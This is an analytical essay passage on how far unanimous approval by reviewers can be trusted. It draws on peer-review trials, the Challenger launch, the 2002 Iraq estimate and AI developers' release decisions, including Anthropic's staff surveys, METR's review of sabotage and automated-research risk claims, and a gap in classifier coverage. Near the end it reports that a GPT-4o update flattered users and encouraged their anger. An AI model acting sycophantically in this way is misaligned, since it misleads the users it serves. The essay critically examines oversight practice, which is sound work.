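These figures probably overstate how much competent reviewers of a release would disagree. The conference accepts only about a quarter of submissions, so its committees must choose among many papers of similar merit, and they can reject a faultless paper for having little originality. Disagreement fell to 16 per cent when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted neighbouring verdicts as consistent for papers the area chair had marked as borderline.

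Reviewers also had to flag papers that raised ethical concerns, a task closer to reviewing a release for risks. Among the papers with two committees, one set of committees flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but both flagged only three of the same papers. If every flag was justified and the committees noticed problems independently, about 170 papers deserved a flag, and each set of committees missed more than six in seven of them. Alternatively, many of the flags may have been mistaken. Either way, the absence of a flag was weak evidence that a paper raised no ethical problem.

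To check the committees' accuracy, Cortes and Lawrence counted each paper's citations seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, citations had no significant correlation with the reviewers' scores. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to receive more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. However, citations measure influence, and an influential paper can still be wrong.

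They also warn that consistency does not prove correctness. Two committees would agree perfectly if both chose papers by the length of the reference list. After correcting for how generous each reviewer was, they attribute about half of the variation in reviewers' scores to opinions peculiar to one reviewer. They call the shared half objective quality, but it would also include any fashion or mistaken belief common to all the reviewers.

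### Who opens the discussion

*A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the first person to speak sways the decision. The trial took place at ICML 2020, a large machine-learning conference, where reviewers wrote separate reviews, then read each other's and discussed each submission online.

The trial covered 1,544 seemingly borderline papers whose reviewers had given different scores. For 755 papers chosen at random, the researchers asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion. For the other 789, they asked the least favourable. In both groups they later asked the reviewer at the other extreme to join in, so that the groups would differ only in who was asked first. Reviewers and area chairs did not know about the experiment.

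The requests changed who spoke first. The most favourable reviewer opened the discussion of 53 per cent of papers in the first group and 9 per cent in the second. The opening reviewers' initial scores averaged 4.0 in the first group and 2.8 in the second, on a scale from 1 to 6.

The conference accepted 21 per cent of the papers in the first group and 25 per cent of those in the second, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. If reviewers followed the first speaker, the first group should have had the higher rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 8 percentage points in favour of the second group to 1 point in favour of the first. Asking a favourable reviewer to open the discussion therefore probably helped a paper little, if at all. Many reviewers did not open the discussion when asked, so speaking first could have had a somewhat larger effect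 than the request did.

Reviewers' scores still moved closer together, as the estimates did in the Zurich experiment. The spread of the scores shrank by about a fifth in both groups, while the average hardly changed.

Stelmakh and colleagues cite a study by Hofer and colleagues (2000) that gives a reason for caution about such convergence. Pairs of reviewers assessed the quality of medical care, and discussion increased agreement within pairs but not between them. If discussion had brought each pair closer to the truth, different pairs should also have come closer to each other. An organisation could make the same comparison by having two panels discuss the same release separately.

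### Seeing other reviewers' scores

The ICML trial could not measure the effect of seeing colleagues' scores, because reviewers in both groups saw them. *Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* (Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that varied the scores that reviewers saw. In it, 277 faculty members at American medical schools assessed research proposals, then saw invented scores attributed to other reviewers. They revised their own scores 47 per cent of the time. They seldom raised very low scores, and the most highly cited researchers revised less often than others.

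Jacqueline Lane and colleagues (2022), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, studied how 369 evaluators of 97 projects revised their scores after seeing other scores. Evaluators who saw lower scores than their own reduced theirs by more than those who saw higher scores increased theirs. Those who saw lower scores also paid more attention to a project's weaknesses.

Changing a score in this situation may be reasonable. The evaluators had no reason to think the other scores were invented, and a real colleague's low score might well have reflected a fault they had missed. But the revised scores were no longer independent assessments of the project. Neither experiment measured whether the revised scores were more accurate.

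The asymmetry that Lane and colleagues found gives some reason to trust unanimous approval. If criticism spreads more easily than praise, a panel that sees one low score should be more likely to turn against a release than to change the critic's mind. This protection works only if the critic records the low score.

### Careers and colleagues

Most experts on FDA committees and conference panels have other jobs, whereas members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, work together for years under a powerful chair. In 1993 they learned that the Federal Reserve had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the committee agreed to publish the transcripts with a five-year delay.

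Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee became less willing to disagree openly with Chairman Alan Greenspan's rate proposals after the committee agreed in 1993 to publish transcripts of its meetings, apparently because their dissent would become public. The study compares one committee before and after this change, so other events of the 1990s could have contributed.

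*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, 2018) used software to analyse the topics members discussed. It compared newer members, who still had reputations to make, with more experienced ones. Newer members conformed more after 1993, but they also came better prepared. A measure of how far members influenced later discussion suggested that the better preparation outweighed the conformity. So the committee's discussions could have become more useful while its agreement became less informative. Neither study could establish whether the committee set better interest rates as a result.

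Lee Epstein, William Landes and Richard Posner (2011) argue in *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* that American federal judges sometimes join a majority they disagree with, even though they hold office for life and have little reason to fear for their jobs if they dissent. A dissent takes time to write, makes more work for the majority and can strain relations with colleagues. The paper's term for this reluctance is dissent aversion.

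Their data from the federal courts of appeals, where judges usually sit in panels of three, fit this account. Dissents were rarer where judges had more cases to decide, and more common in courts with more judges and wider ideological differences. In a large court, a judge is less likely to sit again soon with colleagues she has annoyed by dissenting. These are correlations between courts, and they don't show how often a silent judge would have been right. But they suggest that a reviewer with a secure job may still sign off on a release she doubts if she is busy and has to keep working with the same people.

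### Why the findings differ

ICML reviewers wrote down their verdicts before seeing anyone else's, whereas members of an FDA drug committee before 2007 could hear several votes before casting their own. This difference may explain why early votes seem to have influenced the FDA committees while the choice of first speaker had no clear effect at ICML. That explanation also fits Deutsch and Gerard's finding that students yielded much less after writing down their own answers.

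The difficulty of the decisions also matters. In Newham and Midjord's simulations, voting in turn does the most harm when members' own evidence is weak. The FDA convenes committees for its hardest questions, so their unanimity rate is a poor standard for panels that mostly see easy cases.

These figures are also harder to apply to an internal panel because its members face different incentives. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* points out that the FDA's experts are outsiders, and suggests that disagreeing may have worse consequences for members of a permanent committee within an organisation. Reviewers of a release, like judges, have to keep working with each other, and their managers can also affect their careers. Newham and Midjord's estimate that 9 per cent of votes followed earlier ones could therefore be too low for an internal panel whose members announce their verdicts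 in turn.

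## Inquiries into decisions that went wrong

Votes and scores show what reviewers reported. After a disaster, investigators can sometimes also establish what the reviewers thought, because they can read internal documents and question people under oath. Official inquiries did this for the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger and for a 2002 American intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons. Historians and psychologists have tried to do it for the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba.

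### The night before Challenger's launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its two booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. The fullest account of the decision to launch is in the *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, by the Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate.

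NASA's readiness reviews began with the contractors and rose through three further levels of management. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, certified them on January 9. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, endorsed the certificate six days later. The managers above him were, in ascending order, Stanley Reinartz, also at Marshall; Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager; and Jesse Moore at headquarters. The reviews produced several inches of paper, none of which mentioned the O-ring problems.

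On January 27, a forecast of temperatures well below freezing alarmed Thiokol's engineers in Utah. That evening, 34 people in Utah, at Marshall in Alabama and at the launch site in Florida joined a teleconference. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol specialist on the joints, explained that cold made the O-rings harder and slower to seal. After the coldest launch so far, at 53°F, he had found jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that hot gas had passed the first one. Someone pointed out that gas had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had left far more soot, but he had no data to quantify the danger. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.

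George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy disputed the engineers' reading of the data. Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's booster manager, who had just said he could not recommend a launch, asked for five minutes to confer, but Thiokol muted its line for half an hour.

Four managers and about ten engineers took part in the private discussion. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson again argued against launching, and stopped when nobody seemed to be listening. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favour. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four managers made the decision themselves. Boisjoly testified that nobody polled him. When the Rogers Commission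 asked Mason whether he had pressured a subordinate to change his mind, he said he hoped not, but accepted that people could see it that way.

Thiokol then rejoined the call, and Kilminster read out the reasons for launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody replied. The NASA participants had heard the engineers' first objections but not the ones they repeated during the break. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for delay after the call, without success.

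Around midnight, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about bad weather in the area where ships would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that his level of management was responsible for that issue and had resolved it. At about five in the morning, the two men told Marshall's director, William Lucas, about the issue. Lucas recalled hearing that Thiokol and Marshall had "a unanimous position". Aldrich, Moore and the launch director testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

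### What the agreement was worth

If Mason had polled everyone in the room, the vote could not have been unanimous, because two engineers had just objected. Boisjoly recalled in the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment* that two others had spoken only a few sentences and the rest had said nothing for or against launching. He believed that Mason later took remarks by some of this last group as support for the launch.

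Lucas heard that two organisations agreed, but neither had reached its conclusion independently. Hardy would not launch unless Thiokol approved, and Lund testified that Hardy's reaction had made him wonder what he had missed. Each side therefore had reason to treat the other's judgment as a check on its own. Mason accepted that Thiokol was in effect making the decision to launch.

The burden of proof had also reversed. Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready. That night, Lund said, its managers tried to prove that the boosters would not work, but could not. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that such proof was impossible, because five of the joints held even on the day of the accident.

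In the earlier example, a reviewer who examines a flawed release has a one-in-five chance of finding proof of the flaw. If she signs whenever she lacks proof, she approves every sound release and 80 per cent of flawed ones. When five independent reviewers follow this rule, their unanimous approval has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.8⁵, or about 3. The ratio would be 243 if they refused to sign whenever they found anything suspicious.

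An objection can fail without anyone suppressing it, as happened with a separate concern about ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, worried that the ice might damage it. The head of its space division said he had told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought a launch unsafe. One of them told Aldrich's team that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich understood this as a reservation rather than a refusal. The Commission found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous but also criticised NASA's response. William Rogers, who chaired the Commission, complained of people who had voted "maybe". According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, he wanted a process that required people to take a stand and recorded it.

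### Groupthink or a risk that had become normal

Several of Janis's symptoms of groupthink fit what happened that evening. Mason put pressure on Lund, Reinartz treated silence as agreement, and he and Mulloy kept unwelcome news from Aldrich, as a mindguard would. But the participants worked for a customer and a contractor at three sites, so they were unlikely to be a cohesive group. Boisjoly and Thompson censored their doubts only after they had lost the argument.

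The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging to accommodate a major customer. McDonald told the Commission that Thiokol "was directed to reassess" its data, but Mulloy denied this and said that Thiokol itself had asked for the break.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan looked further back in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, engineers and managers had repeatedly found O-ring damage after earlier flights, analysed it and judged the risk acceptable. Each safe return made further damage easier to accept, until damage the design had never allowed for seemed normal. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. She argues that the managers followed NASA's rules that night and applied a standard of acceptable risk the organisation had developed over years.

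Much of the Commission's evidence supports her. In July 1985, NASA placed a constraint on launches because of the O-rings, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last flight. His project did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the damage never entered the system that tracked anomalies from flight to flight. Even Boisjoly had accepted a rationale for flying in normal conditions, and he presented it during the teleconference.

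Six safe flights were weak evidence that the joint was sound. A joint that failed on one flight in seven, on average, would still get through six flights in a row about 40 per cent of the time.

Vaughan's account explains better than groupthink does why successive reviews approved the same defect. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which reviewed the Commission's work, similarly blamed years of poor technical decisions more than poor communication. But a standard that developed over years cannot by itself explain why Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation in half an hour.

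The record therefore indicates that unanimity arose in different ways at different stages. The certificates of early January all stemmed from a belief, inherited from earlier flights, that the joint had an ample margin of safety. During the teleconference, engineers objected openly, and managers obtained agreement by applying pressure and choosing whom to consult. No one then voiced the dissent when Reinartz asked for it, and he and Mulloy kept it from reaching Aldrich and Moore.

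### The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons

A National Intelligence Estimate is the American intelligence agencies' most authoritative written judgment on a question. Senior representatives of the agencies approve it together, and any agency can add a footnote dissenting from part of it. On October 1, 2002, they approved an estimate stating that Iraq "has chemical and biological weapons" and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. By July 2004, nobody had found such weapons (PBS, 2004).

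Most of the estimate's main judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). The agencies had relied heavily on United Nations inspectors until the inspectors left Iraq in 1998, and then had no human source inside the country reporting on these weapons. The claim that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile laboratories came largely from one man, code-named Curve Ball, whom American intelligence officers could not question directly. The CIA had information about the reliability of its two main sources on the laboratories, but most biological weapons analysts at other agencies did not receive it.

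The committee used "layering" to mean building an assessment mainly on earlier assessments without carrying their uncertainty forward. In its clearest example, analysts thought that the presence of a particular tanker truck might indicate chemical or biological weapons activity. They judged, largely on this basis, that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. They then concluded from this judgment that Iraq had started making chemical agents again and had stockpiled as much as 500 metric tons, much of it in the past year. Readers of the estimate could not tell how heavily the conclusion depended on the truck.

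Suppose there was a 70 per cent chance that the truck was a sign of weapons activity, a 70 per cent chance that such activity meant Iraq was moving chemical weapons, and a 70 per cent chance that moving them meant it had made new ones. The chance that all three steps held would be 0.7³, or about 34 per cent. An analyst who treated each step as established would report the conclusion as fact, even though the evidence made it less likely than not.

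The committee blamed "group think" for the agencies' shared presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes. Analysts tended to believe sources who described such programmes and to assume that sources who denied them were lying or ignorant. They attributed missing evidence to Iraqi deception. Officials told intelligence collectors to find out where the weapons were and how many Iraq was making, but never whether it had any. A panel that reads all evidence as support for its conclusion will approve almost automatically, even if its members are sincere and hard-working.

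The agencies also skipped checks that might have exposed the presumption. They prepared the estimate in less than three weeks, when three to six months was typical, and did not submit it to outside experts. The vice chairman of the council that produced it told the committee that outsiders would only have been an "amen chorus", since nobody held a different view. CIA contractors separately analysed some aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy, but they finished in a day and used only information from the CIA.

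Some agencies did dissent on particular points.

| Claim | Who disagreed | What happened to the dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq wanted the aluminium tubes for enriching uranium | The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau | The classified estimate included it. The public version mentioned disagreement but did not name the agencies |
| Iraq probably intended its small drones to deliver biological weapons | The Air Force | The classified estimate included it in a footnote. The public version left it out |
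| Iraq had chemical and biological weapons | No agency | |

Analysts had been arguing about the tubes since the spring of 2001. George Tenet, the CIA's director and the President's principal intelligence adviser, told the committee that he first learned of the disagreement in September 2002, when work on the estimate began. CIA analysts wrote the President's daily briefings and did not have to include other agencies' views in them. The CIA had also tested the tubes without inviting the Energy Department's experts because, as one analyst explained, "we were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

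CIA officials kept dissent about the tubes from senior readers for more than a year. There was no dissent about chemical and biological weapons, and the record supports a common cause for the agencies' agreement. They had all begun with the same presumption and drawn on the same thin evidence, so each could sincerely approve the estimate, and a secret ballot would not have changed the result. The committee found no evidence that political pressure had caused the errors, though three of its Democratic members wrote separately that analysts had worked under intense pressure.

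### The Bay of Pigs

In April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. His forces defeated them within three days and captured most of them. President Kennedy had inherited the plan from the Eisenhower administration and discussed it with his advisers for weeks before approving it.

Janis made this decision the leading example in *Victims of Groupthink*. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff, had sent the President memoranda opposing the invasion but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for it. Robert Kennedy, the President's brother, took Schlesinger aside and told him not to press his objections because the President had made up his mind. Under Secretary of State Chester Bowles also wrote a memorandum against the plan, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not pass it to the President. Janis called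 both Robert Kennedy and Rusk mindguards.

At a meeting on April 4, Senator William Fulbright, a guest from outside the administration, spoke strongly against the invasion. Kennedy did not open Fulbright's points to discussion and went on asking the others for their verdicts. Several approved, and the meeting ended before Schlesinger's turn. In Asch's experiments, having an ally made students more willing to dissent, but Fulbright's objection did not have that effect on the advisers who spoke after him. They may have believed in the plan, or they may have given more weight to the President's apparent preference than to a visitor's speech.

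Kennedy also received a military assessment that didn't convey how uncertain success was. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told him that an earlier version of the plan had a "fair chance" of success. In *Bay of Pigs* (1979), the journalist Peter Wyden reported that the officer responsible for the assessment had put the chance at about three in ten. Kennedy's advisers could easily have taken "fair chance" to mean better odds than that.

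The Stanford psychologist Roderick Kramer reassessed Janis's account in *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later* (1998), using records and recollections that became available after Janis wrote. He concluded that Kennedy's political calculations explained the decision better than a cohesive group's wish to agree. Kennedy had called for stronger action against Castro during his election campaign. Cancelling the invasion would have made him look weak and left more than a thousand disappointed exiles who could talk publicly about the plan. He insisted on changes that hid American involvement, such as a quieter landing place, even though they reduced the chance of military success.

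Both explanations can be partly true, because advisers who sense that a president has political reasons to proceed may keep quiet. McCauley's finding that some of the advisers agreed in public without being convinced in private fits either one. More open discussion might have corrected a group's illusion about the plan, but if, as Kramer argues, the president understood the risk and accepted it for political reasons, he could have heard every objection and still gone ahead.

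The record suggests that the advisers reached agreement mainly by staying silent, and that there was a common cause behind it. They relied on the CIA officials who had designed the plan to judge its chances of success, and those officials had not consulted the CIA's own intelligence analysts. Some dissent did reach Kennedy. He had heard Fulbright and read Schlesinger, but Bowles's memorandum stopped at Rusk.

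### What failures alone cannot establish

All three inquiries began because something had gone wrong, and everyone involved knew the outcome. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how a historical event had ended judged that ending more predictable than people who did not, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. The Senate committee's staff tried to guard against this by setting aside post-war discoveries until they had analysed the earlier intelligence, but they still knew that no weapons had turned up.

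Hindsight affects witnesses too. The launch director testified that he would have stopped Challenger's launch if he had known about the engineers' recommendation, and the Commission thought it highly unlikely that the top officials would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts. Both may have been right, but Aldrich heard Rockwell's concern about the ice that morning and proceeded after his own engineers reassured him. Lucas, who had known that some people at Thiokol were worried, defended the process even after the accident, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Defend Methods, Score Engineers*.

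The more serious limitation is that investigators rarely examine decisions that turned out well, a problem Aldag and Fuller also found in research on groupthink. The argument about the O-rings had the same weakness. In the teleconference, both sides compared flights on which the rings had been damaged, at 53°F and at 75°F, and could not agree whether temperature mattered. Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, showed that the pattern is much clearer when flights without ring damage are included. Damage occurred on all four flights below 65°F but on only three of the 19 warmer flights with data.

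The Senate report contains a small comparison of this kind. CIA officials withheld details about sources from other agencies' analysts in work on both Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorism, yet the committee found that the conclusions about terrorism had so far proved accurate. It also judged the estimate's section on ballistic missiles reasonable, although the same agencies had produced it in the same three weeks as the rest. The committee warned that skilful analysts can be completely wrong and careless ones completely right. So the faults it found may be common in estimates that nobody investigates.

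To measure how informative unanimity is, researchers would need a set of approvals, some that turned out well and some that turned out badly, from the same organisation and period and of similar difficulty. People who did not know the outcomes would have to examine the records. Final signatures would be useless for this purpose, because NASA certified every shuttle it launched, including the 24 that flew before Challenger's last mission and returned safely. The researchers would have to find out whether anyone at any level had objected, and how far up the organisation the objection was passed.

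Suppose nobody had objected in 80 per cent of the approvals that turned out well and in 60 per cent of those that turned out badly. The absence of objections would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Researchers would need around 50 failures and 200 successes to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference. Few organisations have had that many disasters, so the study would have to include smaller failures, such as product recalls and faults that engineers discovered in time. The organisation would also need to have kept records of mistaken objections that were as good as its records of correct ones.

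## What AI developers' records show about internal agreement

After a disaster, investigators have to work out from files and memories what the reviewers thought. AI developers publish some of what their reviewers thought when they announce a model, before anyone knows whether the decision was right. Most of it appears in system cards, long documents describing a model's tests and the developer's conclusions. One of Anthropic's system cards is detailed enough for an outsider to follow how a divided staff survey became a unanimous result.

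### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Its policy made that ability a threshold, partly because models that do AI research could speed up progress until the company's methods for assessing risk no longer worked. If a model reached the threshold, Anthropic would have to show in writing that it had identified and reduced the risks of the model pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

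Automated tests could no longer settle whether the model had the ability, because it scored above most of the limits Anthropic had set for ruling that out. On one task it made code run 427 times faster, and Anthropic estimated that even a 300-fold gain represented about 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic said in the model's *System Card* (2026) that its decision rested primarily on a survey of 16 technical staff.

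Anthropic asked 16 people whether, with three months of improvements to the software around it, the model would probably be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, and that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

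The decision belonged to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the 16 survey respondents did not sign anything. The two decision-makers had a report from the evaluation teams and a critique of it from another team, Alignment Stress Testing. But the survey was the main evidence, so its unanimity was important.

The first answers are reassuring in that five of the 16 people gave the answer that would have made more work for their employer, so approval was far from automatic. The pressure to rule out the threshold was also weaker than it might seem, because the model already had the level of security that the threshold required, and Anthropic had promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

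### METR's criticisms

Anthropic relied on the survey again in its Risk Report of February 2026, where it argued that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI models can do, reviewed that argument with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) defines a significant issue as one that creates real uncertainty about a claim, and a minor issue as one that is very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

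| Objection | METR's rating |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer that staff could give was "unlikely", meaning under 50 per cent | Significant |
| Staff may be poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant |
| Anthropic assumed, without arguing for it, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant |
| Models could greatly speed up AI research without automating all of it | Significant |
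| Anthropic questioned only the staff whose answers implied more risk | Minor |
| The survey's title and wording may have encouraged answers that ruled the threshold out | Minor |
| Only 16 people took part | Minor |

The limited choice of answers was a serious fault because Anthropic wanted to conclude that the risk was very low. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 1 per cent would have ticked the same box as 16 who each put it at 40 per cent. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1 per cent, or letting staff enter any percentage.

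In a trial METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, when the tools had slowed them down by 19 per cent. If Anthropic's staff also overrated AI, the model was further from the threshold than they thought. But METR's concern was that such judgments are unreliable, especially when people have spent little time with a model.

Anthropic deliberately included people who were not heavy users, because heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged that people with little experience of a model find it hard to judge. Both concerns are reasonable, but a sample of 16 is too small to address both. The staff's estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30 to 700 per cent, so they were either doing very different work or measuring productivity very differently.

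The survey's opening lines described it in fairly neutral terms, as one of the main inputs for ruling the stricter safety level "out or in". But the most important question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this wording might lead staff to understate what the model could do.

Even if everyone answered freely, a sample this small could have missed some disagreement. If one in six of Anthropic's technical staff had believed the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would have included none of them about 5 per cent of the time.

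### What the follow-up was worth

Anthropic's final count was also wrong by one. The company told METR that one of the five staff had never directly said that the threshold was not met and "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent, some of them after a conversation, and one did not answer the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, and left the objection out of its updated review.

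METR worried that staff might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on these five staff members, though it had seen only summaries of what they said.

An outsider can learn something from a withdrawn answer if people who were wrong are more likely to withdraw than people who were right. Suppose that, after a conversation, people who wrongly think the model meets the threshold withdraw that answer 90 per cent of the time, and people who rightly think so withdraw it 30 per cent of the time. If the four respondents who changed their answers did so independently, their withdrawals have a likelihood ratio of 3⁴, or 81, in favour of the model being below the threshold. The ratio falls to 2.7 if people who were right withdraw 70 per cent of the time, and to 1 if they withdraw 90 per cent of the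 time.

Anthropic had good reason to suspect that some of the five had misread the question. But some of the 11 who answered "unlikely" may also have misread it, by imagining a harder threshold than the real one, and nobody checked. Correcting mistakes only among the five will move the total toward "unlikely", even if every conversation is friendly and honest.

### Agreement on other evidence

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It based this judgment on its own tests of the model and on months of use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

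METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's sabotage report that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the report's supporting claims weak. METR would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

Nobody at Anthropic had that evidence when the company decided to release the model. METR's agreement is therefore a good reason to think the staff and executives were right, but it does not show that they had sufficient grounds at the time. Someone who knew only that METR agreed would probably have taken this as a second endorsement of Anthropic's argument, which METR had found inadequate.

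Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could also remove sensitive information from the review or veto its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR was free to tell the public that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if it was never published. METR says it wants future agreements to allow the company only to remove sensitive information. When a company can veto publication, a favourable review is weak evidence of independence, because the company might have blocked an unfavourable one. This review is better evidence because it rejects Anthropic's main argument.

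### Claude Mythos Preview

Two months later, Anthropic surveyed staff about a more powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, and this time did not contact anyone afterwards. It reported the results in the model's *System Card* (2026), dated April 7.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| Thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher | 2 | 1 |
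| Thought it had an even or better chance of doing so within three months | 3 | 4 |
| Follow-up with these people | All five | None |
| Result that Anthropic emphasised | 0 of 16 | 1 of 18 already, 4 at 50 per cent |

Staff's first answers were similar for the two models. About 31 per cent saw a real possibility of replacement with Opus 4.6 and 28 per cent with Mythos Preview, although Anthropic described the newer model as a striking leap in capability. An outsider who compared only the published conclusions might think that staff had become more worried, because the number who saw that possibility rose from none to five. But the earlier number had fallen to none after a clarifying conversation, and Anthropic suspected that a similar conversation would have lowered the later one.

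Surveys this small cannot reliably detect a difference of even 20 or 30 percentage points. The staff may also have become harder to impress as they got used to better models. Whatever the reason, the similar answers suggest that such a survey is not sensitive enough to show when a model is approaching the threshold.

Anthropic had also changed its threshold. Under the new version of its policy, a model would meet the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The company said the survey was consistent with Mythos Preview falling short of this, but it based that conclusion mainly on its experience of using the model every day. The Responsible Scaling Officer made the judgment after talking with employees and watching how research was going.

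Such a judgment may draw on far more information than 18 answers, but an outsider cannot tell how many employees agreed or whether any objected. Anthropic admitted that it was hard to explain the basis for the judgment to others, and it published examples of the model's failures. In one, a user caught four factual errors in a tutorial the model had written. In another, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeating identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. Readers can assess these examples themselves, unlike a signature, but they have to trust that Anthropic chose typical ones.

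Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe remained low, but it did not release Mythos Preview to the general public because the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave the model to selected partners to defend against attacks. The company noted that its policy had not required this restriction. A formal finding of low risk therefore does not mean that everyone thinks a model is ready for release, and the most important caution may come from outside the formal process.

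### The August 2026 Risk Report

In August, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review of all 186 pages, found that the company was noticeably less confident in this rating than before because the model had become too capable for the company's best tests. Anthropic also raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

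The same post mentions a fault that earlier reviewers had missed. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, to reduce the risk that its models will help someone make known chemical or biological weapons. It disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers' coverage and revised its rating of that risk for the worse. More signatures on the earlier rating would not have helped unless one of the signers had tested the classifiers.

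Outsiders might have found the gap sooner. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the company's risk report but had not done so. He thought it should at least request one next time.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has described a case in which it released a product despite doubts that people had expressed. In late April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive ideas. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy.

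OpenAI explained its decision the following month in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had done well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none had specifically identified sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company released the update on the basis of the good measurements, despite the testers' vague unease, and later said this had been the wrong call.

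None of the measurements could detect sycophancy. Many people enjoy flattery, so users were probably at least as likely to approve of a sycophantic update as of a sound one. Their approval therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1 or less as evidence that the update was sound rather than sycophantic. Only the testers, who had talked to the model and formed their own impressions, had evidence that could have revealed the problem.

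Even a vague objection can justify a delay. Suppose that 80 per cent of updates are sound, and that testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of flawed updates and 20 per cent of sound ones. If they feel uneasy about an update, the probability that it is sound falls from 80 per cent to about 57 per cent. That is a strong reason to look for a fault before release, though far from proof of one.

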